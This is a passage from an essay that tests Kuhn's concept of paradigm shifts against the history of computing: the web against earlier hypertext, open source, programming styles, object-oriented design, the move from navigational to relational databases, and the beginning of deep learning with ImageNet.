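These are Kuhn-losses, although others have made up for some of them. *The Internet runs on Proposed Standards*, a post to an internet history mailing list, describes the web as a pared-down core of hypertext, with reverse links left for others to add. Google's PageRank depends on such links, which Google has to reconstruct by reading the pages they come from. A site such as Wikipedia can also offer lists of incoming links and old versions, because one organisation controls all its pages.

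The two sides applied different standards. Maurer's group thought a system that let its links break was badly made, whereas Berners-Lee thought a system that most of the world could not join had failed at its main purpose. Each design did well by its own side's standard, which is what Kuhn would expect in a revolution.

There is much less evidence that concepts changed. A "link" had been a record joining two documents and became an address written in one of them, but both sides could describe the difference exactly. In *Prior Experience* (1994), Berners-Lee told a European hypertext conference that he had himself written a program with typed links in 1980. In *An Evaluation of the World Wide Web as a Platform*, Connolly (1995) was able to judge the web against Douglas Engelbart's requirements for an open system of linked documents.

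The web did not fully replace the older hypertext research either. When the hypertext and web conferences held a debate by live link in 1997, the hypertext side was struggling to contain its bitterness, according to Electronic Book Review's *Hypertext '97*. But hypertext researchers kept working, and in the 1990s some of them developed spatial hypertext, in which people arrange notes on a screen and the software infers connections from their positions. In *Reviving Advanced Hypertext*, Nielsen (2005) praised Berners-Lee for stripping hypertext "to the bone" and then asked for typed links and overview maps to be brought back. Anderson and Millard count seven strands of continuing research and think no simple definition of the field covers them all.

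For hypertext researchers, the web is at most a borderline case of a paradigm shift. Some of their standards changed, but their consensus was loose, they understood the rival design, and many kept working on their old problems.

### Network engineers: a new application with new problems

The web needed little from the network. CERN's paper called HTTP "a trivial protocol on top of TCP", and routers treated its packets like any others. FTP was already a standard way to fetch files over the internet, but an FTP client had to log in before requesting a file and then use a second connection to receive it. This was too slow for readers following one link after another. HTTP needed only one connection and one short request. Engineers could compare the two protocols by counting the messages each required.

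*The world-wide web* (Berners-Lee, Cailliau and Groff, 1992), published in a networking journal, presented the web as a way to unify existing information services. People could install it alongside those services, and Berners-Lee thought the small size of each step was a major reason for its adoption.

The web's design also resembled the datagram networks that engineers had already accepted. A web server keeps no state about a request after answering it, just as a router keeps none about a packet after forwarding it. The server also doesn't guarantee that the links on a page work. Carpenter, a network engineer at CERN at the time, thought this lack of structure made the web much easier to deploy. The dispute with hypertext researchers in some ways repeated the one over datagrams, which network engineers had already been through.

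Designers of distributed systems, in which many computers work on one task, had a more serious complaint. They wanted a guarantee that an operation would happen completely and only once, or not at all. If someone orders a book on a web page and the connection fails before the reply arrives, the browser can't determine whether the shop received the order. Sending the order again may buy a second copy. Programmers can prevent this by giving each order a number and having the shop's software ignore repeats, which is another use of end-to-end reasoning.

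The web led to new work on networks. Berners-Lee gave the example of a news broadcast that mentions a schoolchild's web page and sends it more visitors than the school's computer can serve. The school then needs a way to copy the page to other computers automatically and to decide how long each copy should last. But engineers worked on such problems while keeping packets, TCP and their measures of delay and capacity. They treated the web as a new and very demanding application.

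### Software firms and a forecast from 1995

*Web Terminals*, a December 1995 editorial in the trade newsletter *Microprocessor Report*, called the web "a major paradigm shift in computing", and then said that it did "not represent much of a threat to Intel or Microsoft". Some later references date the editorial to 1996.

The editorial argued against people who expected the browser to replace the operating system. They thought programs as well as documents would arrive over the web, written in Java, a language that runs on any processor. A $500 terminal with no disk would then be enough for most people, and Intel's processors and Microsoft's Windows would lose much of their value. The editorial objected that such a terminal would depend on a modem. A typical new modem then ran at 28,800 bits a second, so a five-megabyte program would take about 23 minutes to arrive. The editorial also expressed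 doubt that anyone would write many full-sized applications in Java for the web, and said that people wanted to bring work home from the office and play games.

It was right about web terminals, which never became a large market. Microsoft itself bought the best-known maker, WebTV, in 1997. It was also right that the web would lead more people to buy PCs, and that handheld computers with colour screens and wireless connections "could become hot items".

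But the threat came from handhelds, which the editorial did not predict. Nearly all smartphones use processors based on designs from the British company Arm, and hardly any run Windows. In 2017 Google's Android overtook Windows as the operating system people used most to browse the web. The browser also became more of a platform than the editorial predicted, since people now write documents and fill in spreadsheets in browsers, though seldom with Java. The modem was a temporary obstacle, since a connection of 100 million bits a second delivers the same five megabytes in less than half a second.

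The forecast is mostly about which firms would prosper, so it is a poor guide to whether there was a Kuhnian revolution. Its reasoning is more informative. *Microprocessor Report* could state the rival view clearly and assess it by price, speed and storage, the same measures that supporters of web terminals used. Both sides had the same idea of a good computer and disagreed about when the parts would be cheap enough.

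### O'Reilly's new rules for software

Programmers write software as source code, which people can read and change. Companies such as Microsoft usually kept it secret and sold only a version that computers can run. Under an open source licence, anyone may read the code, change it and pass it on. The best-known licence is the GPL, which Richard Stallman created for GNU, his project to write a free operating system. GNU's programs and a central component called Linux together form the system that most people also call Linux.

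Tim O'Reilly, an American publisher of computing books, made the best-known claim that these changes were a paradigm shift. He begins his essay *The Open Source Paradigm Shift* (2004) with Kuhn, quoting Kuhn's remark that a new theory is "seldom or never just an increment to what is already known". He then says that paradigm shifts happen in business as well as in science.

O'Reilly used the IBM PC of 1981 as a precedent. Once other firms were copying it, the hardware became a commodity that buyers could get from any of several suppliers, and the profits moved to Microsoft's software and Intel's processors. Dell understood this and concentrated on cheap production and delivery, while firms that tried to build a better PC fell behind. O'Reilly thought open source developers in 2004 were in IBM's position, because they had changed the rules of the industry without seeing who would benefit.

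O'Reilly described three long-term trends. The first was that software was becoming a commodity. Every browser has to understand HTTP and HTML, so one browser can replace another. Red Hat, the largest seller of Linux, had annual revenues of $126 million, compared with Microsoft's $32 billion. O'Reilly expected the missing profits to reappear elsewhere, following Clayton Christensen's rule that when one layer of a product becomes a commodity, a neighbouring layer usually becomes profitable.

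The second trend was collaboration over networks. In a 2000 speech that O'Reilly Media's *Open Source Software* quotes, he had argued that such collaboration mattered more than the licence, and gave customer reviews on Amazon as one example. The third was software delivered as a service, which companies ran on their own computers and could change at any time.

O'Reilly illustrated this by asking audiences of computer professionals who used Linux and who used Google. Between 20 and 80 per cent raised their hands for Linux, and everyone did for Google. Google ran on about 100,000 Linux servers, so everyone in the room was using Linux. Those who had kept their hands down took "the software you use" to mean the software on the computer in front of them.

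### A chapter that claims the full Kuhnian revolution

O'Reilly used "paradigm shift" loosely, for any profound change in how people see things. By contrast, Elpern and Dascalu (2009) wrote in *A Framework for Understanding the Open Source Revolution* that they meant "the full scientific revolution concept" as Kuhn defined it. Their evidence was that established software companies were hostile to open source while its supporters were excited. But hostility alone doesn't show a shift in Kuhn's sense, because companies also resist competitors they understand well.

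The chapter's main argument is economic. A company's return on a program is the program's value to the company minus its cost. If a program is worth $1,000 a year and the supplier charges $600, the customer gains $400. If an open source alternative forces the price down to $300, the gain rises to $700. Customers prefer openness because it weakens their suppliers. This may be correct, but customers apply the same measure before and after the price falls, so the argument is evidence against a change in standards.

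Elpern and Dascalu also observe that techniques for graphics and databases were valuable secrets in the early 1980s, and that students later programmed them as exercises. The spread of this knowledge helps explain why volunteers could compete with companies, but Kuhn said that knowledge accumulates like this between revolutions. Elpern and Dascalu recommend proprietary software for the most advanced work and open source for established technology, and expect most users to have both. A chemist, by contrast, could hardly have used phlogiston for some experiments and oxygen for others.

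Sharing code was not new either. In *Lessons from Open-Source Software Development* (1999), O'Reilly called "open source" a recent term for an existing tradition. He told BBC News in *Tech guru O'Reilly mashes it up* (2005) that proprietary software had developed as the alternative, from the 1980s. Elpern and Dascalu likewise call open source a return to the scientific method. A community that returns to an older practice can still go through a revolution, but open source had no long-standing consensus on secrecy to overturn.

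### Which changes concern more than business

| Claimed change | Effect on business | Effect on programmers' standards |
|---|---|---|
| Programs become interchangeable | Lower prices and less power for suppliers | Little, since compatibility was already a merit |
| Profits move to services and data | New sources of income | None by itself |
| Strangers develop large programs together | Lower development costs | Considerable: outsiders may inspect and correct the work |
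| Software runs as a service | Subscriptions and advertising replace sales of copies | Considerable: the work no longer ends with a finished version |

Within open source itself, the best evidence of changed standards is the way developers collaborated. In a traditional company, managers planned a program and employees tested it before release. The Linux developers published unfinished work and let strangers find the faults, a method many professionals thought could never produce anything reliable. Yet its supporters wanted programs that worked, as everyone else did, and they defended the method by saying that it found more bugs and involved people who knew what users needed.

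The programs changed even less. Linux follows the design of Unix, an operating system from around 1970 that several companies sold in proprietary versions. Sharma and Adkins, in another chapter of the book that reprinted O'Reilly's essay, describe how the Indian company Infosys moved a client's oil-exploration software from two of those versions to Linux. Indian firms routinely sold such conversions, which would make little sense if proprietary and open-source software belonged to incommensurable frameworks.

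### Whether ideas about software can be a framework

Defenders of the claim can answer that the revolution was elsewhere, in programmers' assumptions about what software is. Kuhn's paradigms included beliefs about what the world contains, and these assumptions can play the same part. For programmers trained on personal computers, a program was a product. They finished a version, customers installed copies, and work began on the next one. A search engine does not fit this description. O'Reilly pointed out that someone with all of Google's source code would still not have Google unless they could also copy and index the whole web. In *Hardware, Software, and Infoware* (1999), he had already described friends who wanted to buy their first computer just to use Amazon, and who did not think of this as using software or even the web.

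The GPL is better evidence for this reply than the show of hands. It was meant to get people who benefited from free software to share their improvements, but the obligation applied only when they distributed copies. Google could alter GPL programs and let millions of people use the results without distributing anything, so the obligation never applied. Careful people who cared a great deal about software had written the old assumption that software reaches users as copies into a legal document, apparently without noticing it. Kuhn thought paradigms work through unnoticed assumptions like this one.

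But the misunderstanding was easy to clear up. O'Reilly's audiences saw the point as soon as he asked the second question, whereas Priestley never accepted oxygen despite decades of argument. In 2007 the Free Software Foundation, which maintains the GPL, published a version that also covers people who use a modified program over a network. This took only one added condition, and the rest of the licence still made sense. Running a program on somebody else's computer was also familiar from the time-sharing services of the 1960s, so the assumption O'Reilly exposed belonged mainly to the personal computer era.

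In *The Net as paradigm*, Weinberger (2012) doubts that the public's understanding of the internet can be a Kuhnian paradigm, because no textbooks, training or professional institutions enforce it. This objection is sound for the public but weaker for programmers, who learn from shared examples and judge one another's work. Programmers who moved from packaged programs to web services faced new problems, such as how to change a program while millions of people are using it, and they came to value quick repair over a perfect release.

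Software as a service is therefore a borderline case for the programmers who moved to it, since their standards changed and one of their concepts changed slightly. Many others kept writing programs for people to install, including phone apps. Open source licensing is a weaker candidate, because a company can run a service on open source or proprietary code, and an open source program can be an ordinary product. Android, for example, is based on Linux, but Praxagora's *Drawing from the library stacks* notes that Google and the phone makers add proprietary software and keep tight control of the phone.

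## Programming styles and database models

Companies that moved their software onto the web kept writing it in much the same styles. Programmers call these styles "programming paradigms", and the best known are procedural, object-oriented and functional. The term comes from Kuhn, but the styles exist side by side, and many programmers use all three. The move to relational databases in the 1970s and 1980s fits Kuhn's account better, because database specialists largely gave up their earlier approach.

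### Floyd's lecture

The Stanford computer scientist Robert Floyd brought the word "paradigm" into programming in his 1978 lecture accepting the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. The published version, *The Paradigms of Programming* (Floyd, 1979), quotes Kuhn three times. Floyd complained that introductory courses taught a language's grammar and some finished programs, but left students to find out for themselves how to design a program. He wanted teachers to identify the techniques that good programmers use, which he called paradigms, and to teach them explicitly.

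One of these techniques is divide and conquer, in which a programmer splits a problem into smaller problems of the same kind, solves those and combines the answers. To put 7, 2, 9, 4 in order, for example, a merge sort program splits the list in half and sorts each half, which gives 2, 7 and 4, 9. It then repeatedly takes the smaller of the two numbers at the front of the halves, which gives 2, 4, 7, 9. Another technique, dynamic programming, solves all the smaller cases first and builds up to the required one. In the early 1960s, most published methods for working out the grammatical structure of a text were slow and gave wrong answers. John Cocke found a fast, simple method that analysed all the shorter pieces of the text first.

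These techniques are closest to what Kuhn called exemplars. Tedre (2006), in *The Development of Computer Science*, reads Floyd this way, and Floyd cited the 1970 edition of Kuhn's book, whose postscript explains the term. But an exemplar is a solved problem that a student can copy, such as a merge sort, whereas divide and conquer is a general rule drawn from many such problems. Floyd wanted to reduce the lessons of exemplars to rules, which Kuhn doubted anyone could do.

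Kiasari (2025), in *Are Programming Paradigms Paradigms?*, argues that Floyd changed the meaning of Kuhn's term. Kuhn's paradigms shape a whole science and succeed one another, while Floyd's can be as small as a sorting technique, and one programmer can use dozens. Kiasari thinks the word is now used so loosely that it can mean a pattern, a principle or an algorithm, and would prefer "methodologies" or "approaches". The criticism is fair if "paradigm" means the disciplinary matrix, but much weaker if it means an exemplar, because every science has many exemplars at once.

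Kiasari also argues that Kuhn's criteria, applied strictly, would make computing pre-paradigmatic, since its schools have never settled on a single approach. Floyd did describe schools of programmers who used Lisp, APL and Algol, each with its own techniques. But they were not rivals like the schools of optics before Newton, which each tried to show that the others were wrong about light. Floyd had long preferred languages like Algol, but he saw what Lisp programmers could do during a sabbatical at MIT and hoped to combine the two approaches. Kuhn had written that a profession ends up ignoring people who cling to an old view. Floyd replied that computing had no way to get rid of such people and that he suspected most of them became managers.

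Kiasari is not convinced that Kuhn's strict criteria deserve so much authority. Kuhn admitted that incompatible schools exist in the sciences, but said they are rare and their competition usually ends quickly. Kuhn never said how rare or how quickly, which makes the claim hard to test.

### One task in three styles

Suppose a bank account contains 100, and a program has to work out the balance after a deposit of 50 and a withdrawal of 30. A procedural program is a series of instructions that change stored values. In the language Python, it might look like this:

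```
balance = 100
for change in [50, -30]:
    balance = balance + change
```

The program adds each change to the number stored under the name `balance`, which goes from 100 to 150 and then to 120.

An object-oriented program keeps the balance together with the operations that may change it. The combination is called an object, and a class is the description from which a program makes objects:

```
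class Account:
    def __init__(self, balance):
        self.balance = balance
    def apply(self, change):
        self.balance = self.balance + change

account = Account(100)
account.apply(50)
account.apply(-30)
```

Other parts of the program are supposed to use `apply` rather than change the number directly. If the bank later decides to refuse overdrafts, a programmer can add the check in one place.

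A functional program, in its pure form, never alters a stored value. It defines the answer in terms of a smaller version of the same question:

```
def final(balance, changes):
    if changes == []:
        return balance
    return final(balance + changes[0], changes[1:])

final(100, [50, -30])
```

If there are no changes, the function returns the starting balance. Otherwise, it adds the first change and works out the balance after the rest. A balance of 100 with two changes left becomes 150 with one left, then 120 with none. Because the function overwrites nothing, it always gives the same answer for the same inputs, which makes it easier to test.

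All three programs are in Python and give 120. Programmers, and the language models that now write much of their code, can mix the styles within one program.

### Whether equal computing power makes the styles one paradigm

Michaelson (2020) argues that the three styles are traditions within a single paradigm. Kuhn's work gives this idea some support. He wrote that quantum mechanics was a paradigm for many groups of scientists but not the same paradigm for all of them, so several overlapping traditions could grow out of it.

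New programming languages coexist with old ones, and the old ones acquire new features. Fortran, Lisp and C have gained object-oriented versions, and Java, an object-oriented language, has gained functional features. Programmers can implement a procedural design fairly easily in an object-oriented language. They can also do so in a functional language, though it is harder because the program has to copy data instead of altering it. Michaelson also found that textbooks and school curricula disagree about what the paradigms are. Their lists have included scripting, event-driven programming and even the difference between high-level and low-level languages.

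The other part of Michaelson's argument is mathematical. In 1936, Alan Turing described a simple imaginary computer, now called a Turing machine. According to the Church–Turing thesis, it can carry out any calculation a person could do by following a fixed procedure. Any full programming language can do everything a Turing machine can, so all such languages can compute the same things. Michaelson infers that the programming styles have the same explanatory power. By this argument, they cannot be separate paradigms in Kuhn's sense, because a new paradigm has to explain things that the old one could not.

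Computing power does not imply explanatory power. An Earth-centred model with enough circles turning on other circles can reproduce any regular planetary path as closely as one likes. It can therefore match the positions that a Sun-centred model gives, but the two models still explain the motions differently.

The inference would also rule out differences that hardly anyone doubts. Machine code, the numerical instructions that a processor carries out, has as much computing power as any language built on it. Yet Tedre reports that a researcher at Bettis, an American nuclear laboratory, wrote a program in an afternoon in the first version of Fortran. Colleagues estimated that the same program would have taken two weeks to write in assembly language, a readable form of machine code, and another two weeks to correct.

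Floyd's example of MYCIN, a program for diagnosing bacterial infections, concerns explanation more directly. MYCIN used a large set of independent rules, each with a condition and a simple action. Floyd said a programmer could have written all of it as an ordinary decision tree. But because the rules were separate, a companion program could trace a wrong diagnosis back to the rule responsible, and a doctor who couldn't program could then correct it. The decision tree would have had the same computing power, but people could understand and improve the rules much more easily.

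Michaelson cites Matthias Felleisen, a specialist in programming languages, for the view that all these languages are equally expressive. But in *On the Expressive Power of Programming Languages*, Felleisen calls it "useless" to compare languages by what they can compute, because most of them can compute the same things. He proposes asking how a program would have to change if the language lacked some feature. If the programmer can replace each use of the feature where it occurs, the feature adds only convenience. For example, an instruction to repeat a step until something is true can be replaced by doing the step once and then repeating it while that thing is false. If the programmer has to reorganise the whole program, the feature made the language more expressive.

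The ability to alter stored values is a feature of the second kind. Suppose the bank wants to count how many changes its program applies. In the object-oriented version, a programmer can add a counter to the account and one line to `apply`. In a language that never alters stored values, the function has to take the count as an extra input and return the new count along with the balance. Every function that calls it, directly or indirectly, has to pass the count along too.

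However, Michaelson's conclusion doesn't depend on the faulty step. Programmers can adopt one style without giving up the others, so the styles fail the replacement test whatever their explanatory power. Kiasari objects that the styles do conflict, since functional programming rejects changing stored values, which procedural programming depends on. But that restriction is a rule about how to write a program, not a claim about the world, and a programmer can follow it in one part of a program and ignore it in another.

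### Whether computer science is mature enough for paradigms

Tedre doubts that computer science as a whole has ever had a paradigm to replace. Its branches work from different assumptions, and some are hostile to one another's research. Tedre also finds it hard to identify anomalies in the history of computing that could have set off a revolution. Fortran, for instance, changed programming enormously, but it did not refute machine code. In Kuhn's terms, the discipline looks more like a science that has not yet acquired a paradigm.

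Tedre allows one exception in programming, the stored-program computer, which has been the basis of nearly all computing since the 1940s. Object-oriented programming does not count as a paradigm shift, because it left the earlier styles in use. A shift would have to replace the stored-program design or make all other programming languages redundant.

Michaelson replies that computer science does have a dominant theory, the theory of what a Turing machine can compute. This is true, but a paradigm also guides which problems people work on and what they consider a good solution, and that theory gives a database designer very little guidance on either.

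A small speciality can have its own paradigm, and Tedre accepts that branches of computer science may have theirs. One can therefore look for a revolution among database specialists without first deciding whether computer science as a whole is a single mature science.

### The software crisis

In October 1968 a NATO committee gathered about fifty programmers, managers and academics in Garmisch, Germany, to discuss why large software projects were so often late, expensive and unreliable. People came to call the problem the "software crisis". It had some of the symptoms Kuhn listed, including open discontent and arguments about fundamentals.

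People were also willing to adopt new methods on trust. Earlier that year Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist, had published a letter arguing that programming languages should abolish the "goto" instruction. Programmers gradually used it less, although, as Tedre points out, nobody had measured how much harm it did. Donald Knuth later showed that well-structured programs could include it. Dijkstra's letter is associated with structured programming, in which programmers break a task into a few simpler tasks, and keep breaking those down until each is easy to program. This method also spread through most organisations without any research to show that it worked as well as its supporters said.

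But a crisis in Kuhn's sense occurs when people who share a framework lose confidence in it. Programmers in 1968 had no agreed method for designing large systems, so they had little to lose confidence in. The difficulty was also limited to one kind of work. Kenneth Kolence, who attended the conference, objected to the word "crisis" and pointed out that there was none in payroll programs or sorting routines. He thought the trouble lay in very large systems, which required more than existing methods could provide. The pressure came mostly from customers who wanted such systems, much as the Dutch government's demand for statistics had strained tabulating machines.

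The crisis also did not end. A decade later Floyd said that software had been in the same state for so long that "software depression" would be a better name. *Paradigmatic Changes in Software Development* (Nerur, Mahapatra and Sircar, 2002) describes another crisis in the mid-1980s, after structured programming had supposedly dealt with the first. Complaints that continue through several changes of method are weak evidence that any particular method has failed. They probably continue because people attempt larger programs whenever their methods improve.

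### Mapping the gap between structured and object-oriented methods

Nerur and colleagues make the strongest case for a Kuhnian revolution in programming methods. They focus on how people analyse a customer's problem and design a system to solve it, more than on how they write code. An analyst using structured methods would describe a bank's data in one diagram, showing customers and accounts, and its processes in another, showing how money moves. A designer would then arrange the program's functions in a hierarchy, with each function controlling those below it. Object-oriented designers combine data and processes from the start, and describe the system as a collection of objects that send each other messages.

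In Nerur and colleagues' account, researchers neglected object-oriented ideas from the 1960s until structured methods ran into trouble with increasingly complex systems. From the mid-1980s there were many rival object-oriented methods, which defined even their basic terms differently. In the mid-1990s three leading designers combined their methods into the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard set of diagrams. A shared body of work developed around it.

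This resembles Kuhn's sequence, but people at the time disagreed about how big a change it was. Fichman and Kemerer (1992) reported a vigorous debate over whether firms adopting object-oriented methods would have to make radical changes or only incremental ones. In 2001 the same three researchers, Sircar, Nerur and Mahapatra, published a study that tried to use citations to measure the difference.

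They used author co-citation analysis, which begins with a list of the most influential authors in a field. For every pair of authors, the researchers count the papers that cite both. Among *n* authors there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so a list of 30 gives 435 counts. They then compare each author's counts with every other author's. Two authors are close if papers tend to cite them alongside the same other people. A statistical program uses these results to draw a map of the field, in which each author stands for a set of ideas.

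Sircar and colleagues studied citations from 1980 to 1994 and found a large gap between structured and object-oriented authors in analysis and design, and a smaller one in implementation (writing the programs). They concluded that programming had changed only incrementally. They called the change in analysis and design "architectural", a term from management research for a change in how the parts of a product fit together.

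The smaller gap makes sense because, as Michaelson observes, once a designer has chosen the classes, writing the code inside them is much like procedural programming. In the bank example, the `apply` function contains the same addition as the procedural version.

The larger gap may mean that the two groups had incompatible ideas, or only that they wrote for different readers. As with the CD index, a heated dispute could hide the gap, because opponents cite each other's work. The data also end in 1994, before UML existed and when, according to Nerur and colleagues, the outcome was uncertain. They acknowledge that the study does not conclusively demonstrate a paradigm shift.

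### One query in two kinds of database

A database management system stores data that many programs share. Before such systems, a program usually had its own files on punched cards or magnetic tape, and read each file from the beginning until it reached the record it needed. Disks let a program go straight to a record. In the early 1960s, Charles Bachman of General Electric used disks to build the Integrated Data Store (IDS). *How Charles Bachman Invented the DBMS, a Foundation of Our Digital World* describes IDS as the first database management system and the template for all later ones.

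Bachman received the Turing Award in 1973, five hundred years after the birth of Copernicus. In his lecture, *The Programmer as Navigator*, Bachman (1973) compared older systems to Ptolemy's astronomy because they put the computer at the centre, with records flowing through it. He wanted programmers to put the database at the centre and think of themselves as navigators moving through it. In his view, the meaning of "input" had changed from "into the computer" to "into the database". He expected the shift to a database-centred view to cause programmers as much anguish as Copernicus had caused astronomers and theologians.

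The comparison exaggerates how sharp the break was. Bachman also said the older systems had been adequate for their time, and he presented the new skills as additions to the old ones. A navigator could still read the records in order, but could also go directly to a record by its number, find all the records that shared some value, or follow links from one record to another.

Suppose someone wants the names of all the employees in department D4, a request that Bachman used as an example. A navigational database links each department's record to the records of its employees, and calls this group of linked records a set. The program has to follow the links:

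1. Find the department record with the code D4.
2. Go to the first employee record in that department's set.
3. Print the name and go to the next record in the set.
4. Repeat step 3 until there are no more records.

In a relational database, departments and employees are in two tables, and each row of the employee table contains a department code. The request in SQL, a language that IBM researchers designed for such databases, is one sentence:

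```
SELECT name FROM employee WHERE department_code = 'D4'
```

A relational query describes the answer and leaves the database system to decide how to find it. Edgar Codd, an English mathematician at IBM's research laboratory in San Jose, proposed this approach in a 1970 paper. He objected that existing programs depended on how the database stored its records, so changing the order, indexes or links of those records could stop a program from working.

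The advantage is clearer in another of Bachman's examples, finding everyone the company hired in 1964 to plan awards for ten years' service. Suppose there are 100,000 employee records, stored 50 to a block on the disk, and 30 of those employees were hired in 1964. Without an index of hiring years, any system has to read all 2,000 blocks. With one, it can find the 30 employees by reading about 30 blocks, plus a few for the index itself. In a navigational system, somebody would have to rewrite the program to use a new index, but a relational system can use it without any change to the SQL request.

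Reading every record in order can be faster than using the index. If the company had hired half its employees in 1964, using the index might mean jumping around the disk up to 50,000 times, while reading everything in order would still take only 2,000 blocks. A relational system's query optimiser estimates how much work each method would take and picks the one that takes less. A navigational programmer had to make this choice when writing the program, and it could become a bad choice as the data changed.

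### The 1974 debate

Codd and Bachman debated the two approaches in May 1974, at a workshop in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Michael Stonebraker, who was then starting to build a relational system at the University of California, Berkeley, later summarised the arguments. Codd's side said that the navigational approach was too complicated, made questions about whole groups of records too hard to program, and had no mathematical foundation. Bachman's side said that business programmers would not understand relational languages and that nobody could make a relational system run efficiently. They added that a navigational database could represent tables too, so little in the proposal was new.

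Experiments could settle the argument about efficiency. During the 1970s IBM built a relational system called System R, and Stonebraker's group built one called Ingres. Their optimisers chose routes well enough to make relational databases practical, and the first commercial products followed around 1980.

The argument about tables is better evidence of a gap between the two sides. Codd's main point was that a program should not have to specify how to reach the data. A navigational database could hold the same data as a set of tables, but that did not address his point. However, Stonebraker was on the winning side and may have made his opponents' case sound weaker than it was.

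### Applying the six tests

| Test | Structured to object-oriented design | Navigational to relational databases |
|---|---|---|
| Prior consensus | Yes, structured methods dominated the textbooks | Yes, but it was only about ten years old |
| Trouble | Chronic complaints about software in general | Little, since the field was growing fast |
| Replacement | Partial, since structured methods survive inside objects | Yes, for people who design database systems |
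| Changed standards | Some: designs should be easy to reuse and extend | Yes: a query should survive changes in storage |
| Changed concepts | Slight | Moderate |
| New normal work | Yes, including reusable design patterns | Yes, including query optimisation |
| Verdict | Borderline for designers, and not a revolution for programmers | Narrowly qualifies for database specialists |

In the database case, the community is the people who designed database systems and the models behind them. They worked for computer manufacturers, sat on standards committees and met at workshops like the one in Ann Arbor. Their strong consensus in 1973 was clear in the speech that introduced Bachman's lecture. Richard Canning, who chaired the award committee, called the navigational standard "the only proposal of stature" for a common design, although Codd had published his paper three years earlier. According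 to Bachman's *Oral History with Thomas Haigh*, that standard drew heavily on IDS, and so did IDMS, a successful product for IBM's mainframes.

The consensus was incomplete, since IBM's main product, IMS, arranged records in hierarchies and did not follow the standard. But IMS programmers also moved from record to record, so both camps shared the assumption that Codd attacked. Canning described databases as a movement in its infancy, with 1,000 to 2,000 systems installed worldwide. Kuhn's chemists had shared the phlogiston theory for much longer than these programmers had shared any assumption.

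There is also some evidence that concepts changed. In a navigational database, the records in a set have an order, and "get the next employee" is a basic instruction. The rows of a relational table have no order, so the instruction makes no sense until someone specifies one. A relationship between records also changed in meaning, from a link that a program follows to a match between values in two tables. Yet the two sides were closer on this point than they may have seemed. Bachman had explained that his sets depended on the same department code appearing in department and employee records, which is also how a relational system connects two tables. SQL programmers also soon had cursors, which step through query results one row at a time.

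The clearest loss concerned chains of unknown length. Bachman described a program that started from an employee and looked up the employee's manager, then the manager's manager, and so on up to the company's president. A navigational program did this with a simple loop. Early SQL could not express it in a single query because the number of steps was not known in advance, and the SQL standard had no way to do so until 1999. Programmers could work around this by writing a loop outside the database, so the Kuhn-loss was modest.

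The new approach gave researchers many puzzles. Besides query optimisation, they worked on normalisation, which means arranging tables so that each fact appears only once. If every employee's row contains the name of the department as well as its code, renaming a department of 40 people means changing 40 rows, and a program that misses one leaves the database inconsistent. Moving the names to a separate table solves this. Codd and others worked out exact conditions that a well-arranged set of tables should satisfy, and students still learn them from worked examples.

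Navigational databases remained in use long after researchers had lost interest in them. The Register (2011) reported that more than a thousand applications still used the kind Bachman had designed, and that the British telephone company BT processed 275 million transactions a day with IDMS. This continued use does not contradict the verdict, but it shows that the verdict does not apply to every user. Many business programmers kept their old programs, and others added SQL requests to programs that they otherwise wrote as before.

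### Later rivals to the relational database

Advocates promoted several later kinds of database as replacements for the relational one. Around 2010 many web companies adopted NoSQL systems, which spread data over many cheap computers. To do this, the designers of most of these systems gave up SQL and some of the guarantees of relational systems, such as the guarantee that a transfer between two accounts will change both balances or neither. One common type, the document database, stores everything about a customer or an order together instead of dividing it among tables.

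Stonebraker and Andrew Pavlo, another American database researcher, reviewed twenty years of such challengers in 2024. They concluded that relational systems had absorbed the best of the new ideas, while most of the challengers had moved towards the relational approach. Relational products added support for storing documents. MongoDB, the best-known document database, added transactions across several documents in 2018 and a way to query its data with SQL in 2021. People reinterpreted "NoSQL" to mean "not only SQL". Stonebraker is hardly a neutral judge, since he has spent his career building mainly relational systems, but the changes to the products are documented.

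The same thing happened more recently with vector databases, which became popular along with language models and find the stored items most similar in meaning to a question. According to Stonebraker and Pavlo, several relational products added this kind of search within about a year. In 2025 Microsoft released a document database built on PostgreSQL, a relational system descended from Stonebraker's work at Berkeley.

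Vendors of the older navigational systems had tried the same strategy. In 1983 the company that sold IDMS added relational features to it, but new customers still chose fully relational products. One reason may be that a relational system could add a new type of data without changing how people queried it, whereas a navigational system with SQL on top still had all the programs that depended on its links.

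Graph databases come closest to reviving Bachman's approach, because they store links between records and are good at following long chains of them. The international SQL standard has included a way to search for patterns of links since 2023, and graph databases got their own standard language, GQL, in 2024. In both languages, though, the user describes a pattern and the system works out how to find it, as Codd wanted.

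## Neural networks and language models

Calling neural networks a paradigm shift can mean that machine learning researchers, who build programs that find patterns in examples, have replaced their framework. It can also mean that programmers have replaced theirs, because language models now write much of their code. These claims need separate evidence because the two groups started with different frameworks.

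### Designed features and learned ones

Researchers in computer vision try to make computers recognise what is in a picture. Until 2012 most of them first designed features, which are image measurements they expected to be useful, and then used a learning method such as a support vector machine to combine the measurements into an answer.

A program can look for an edge, a simple feature, by multiplying the brightness of three pixels in a row by −1, 0 and 1 and adding the results. Brightnesses of 10, 10 and 90 give 80, which indicates a sharp edge, while three equal values give 0. A researcher designing features would choose the three multipliers. A neural network for vision starts with random multipliers, called weights, applies them all over the image, and passes the results through several more layers before giving an answer. During training, the program compares each answer with the correct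 label and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough pictures, some weights in the first layer usually detect edges, although nobody designed them to.

Language processing changed in two steps. Early systems relied on grammars that people wrote by hand. In the 1990s researchers turned to statistical models, which used large collections of text to estimate which words and structures tend to occur together. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a similar move across the whole of AI, from specifying rules to learning them, and says that accurate prediction became the criterion for knowledge. But people still had to describe the data in terms the programs could use. Neural networks automated much of that work in the 2010s.

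### ImageNet as an exemplar

The change in vision has an unusually clear exemplar. In an annual contest that began in 2010, programs sorted photographs from a database called ImageNet into 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each photograph and scored an error only if all five were wrong. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, entered the only neural network, now known as AlexNet. *From inference to prediction* (Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski, 2026) gives AlexNet's error rate as 15.3 per cent and the runner-up's as 26.2 per cent. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2019) gives AlexNet's rate as 16.4 per cent, which was the result for a version trained only on the contest's own pictures.

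The runner-up's error rate was slightly higher than the 25.8 per cent of the best program of 2011. This may be a sign that the older methods were in trouble, but one bad year is not enough to count as a crisis in Kuhn's sense.

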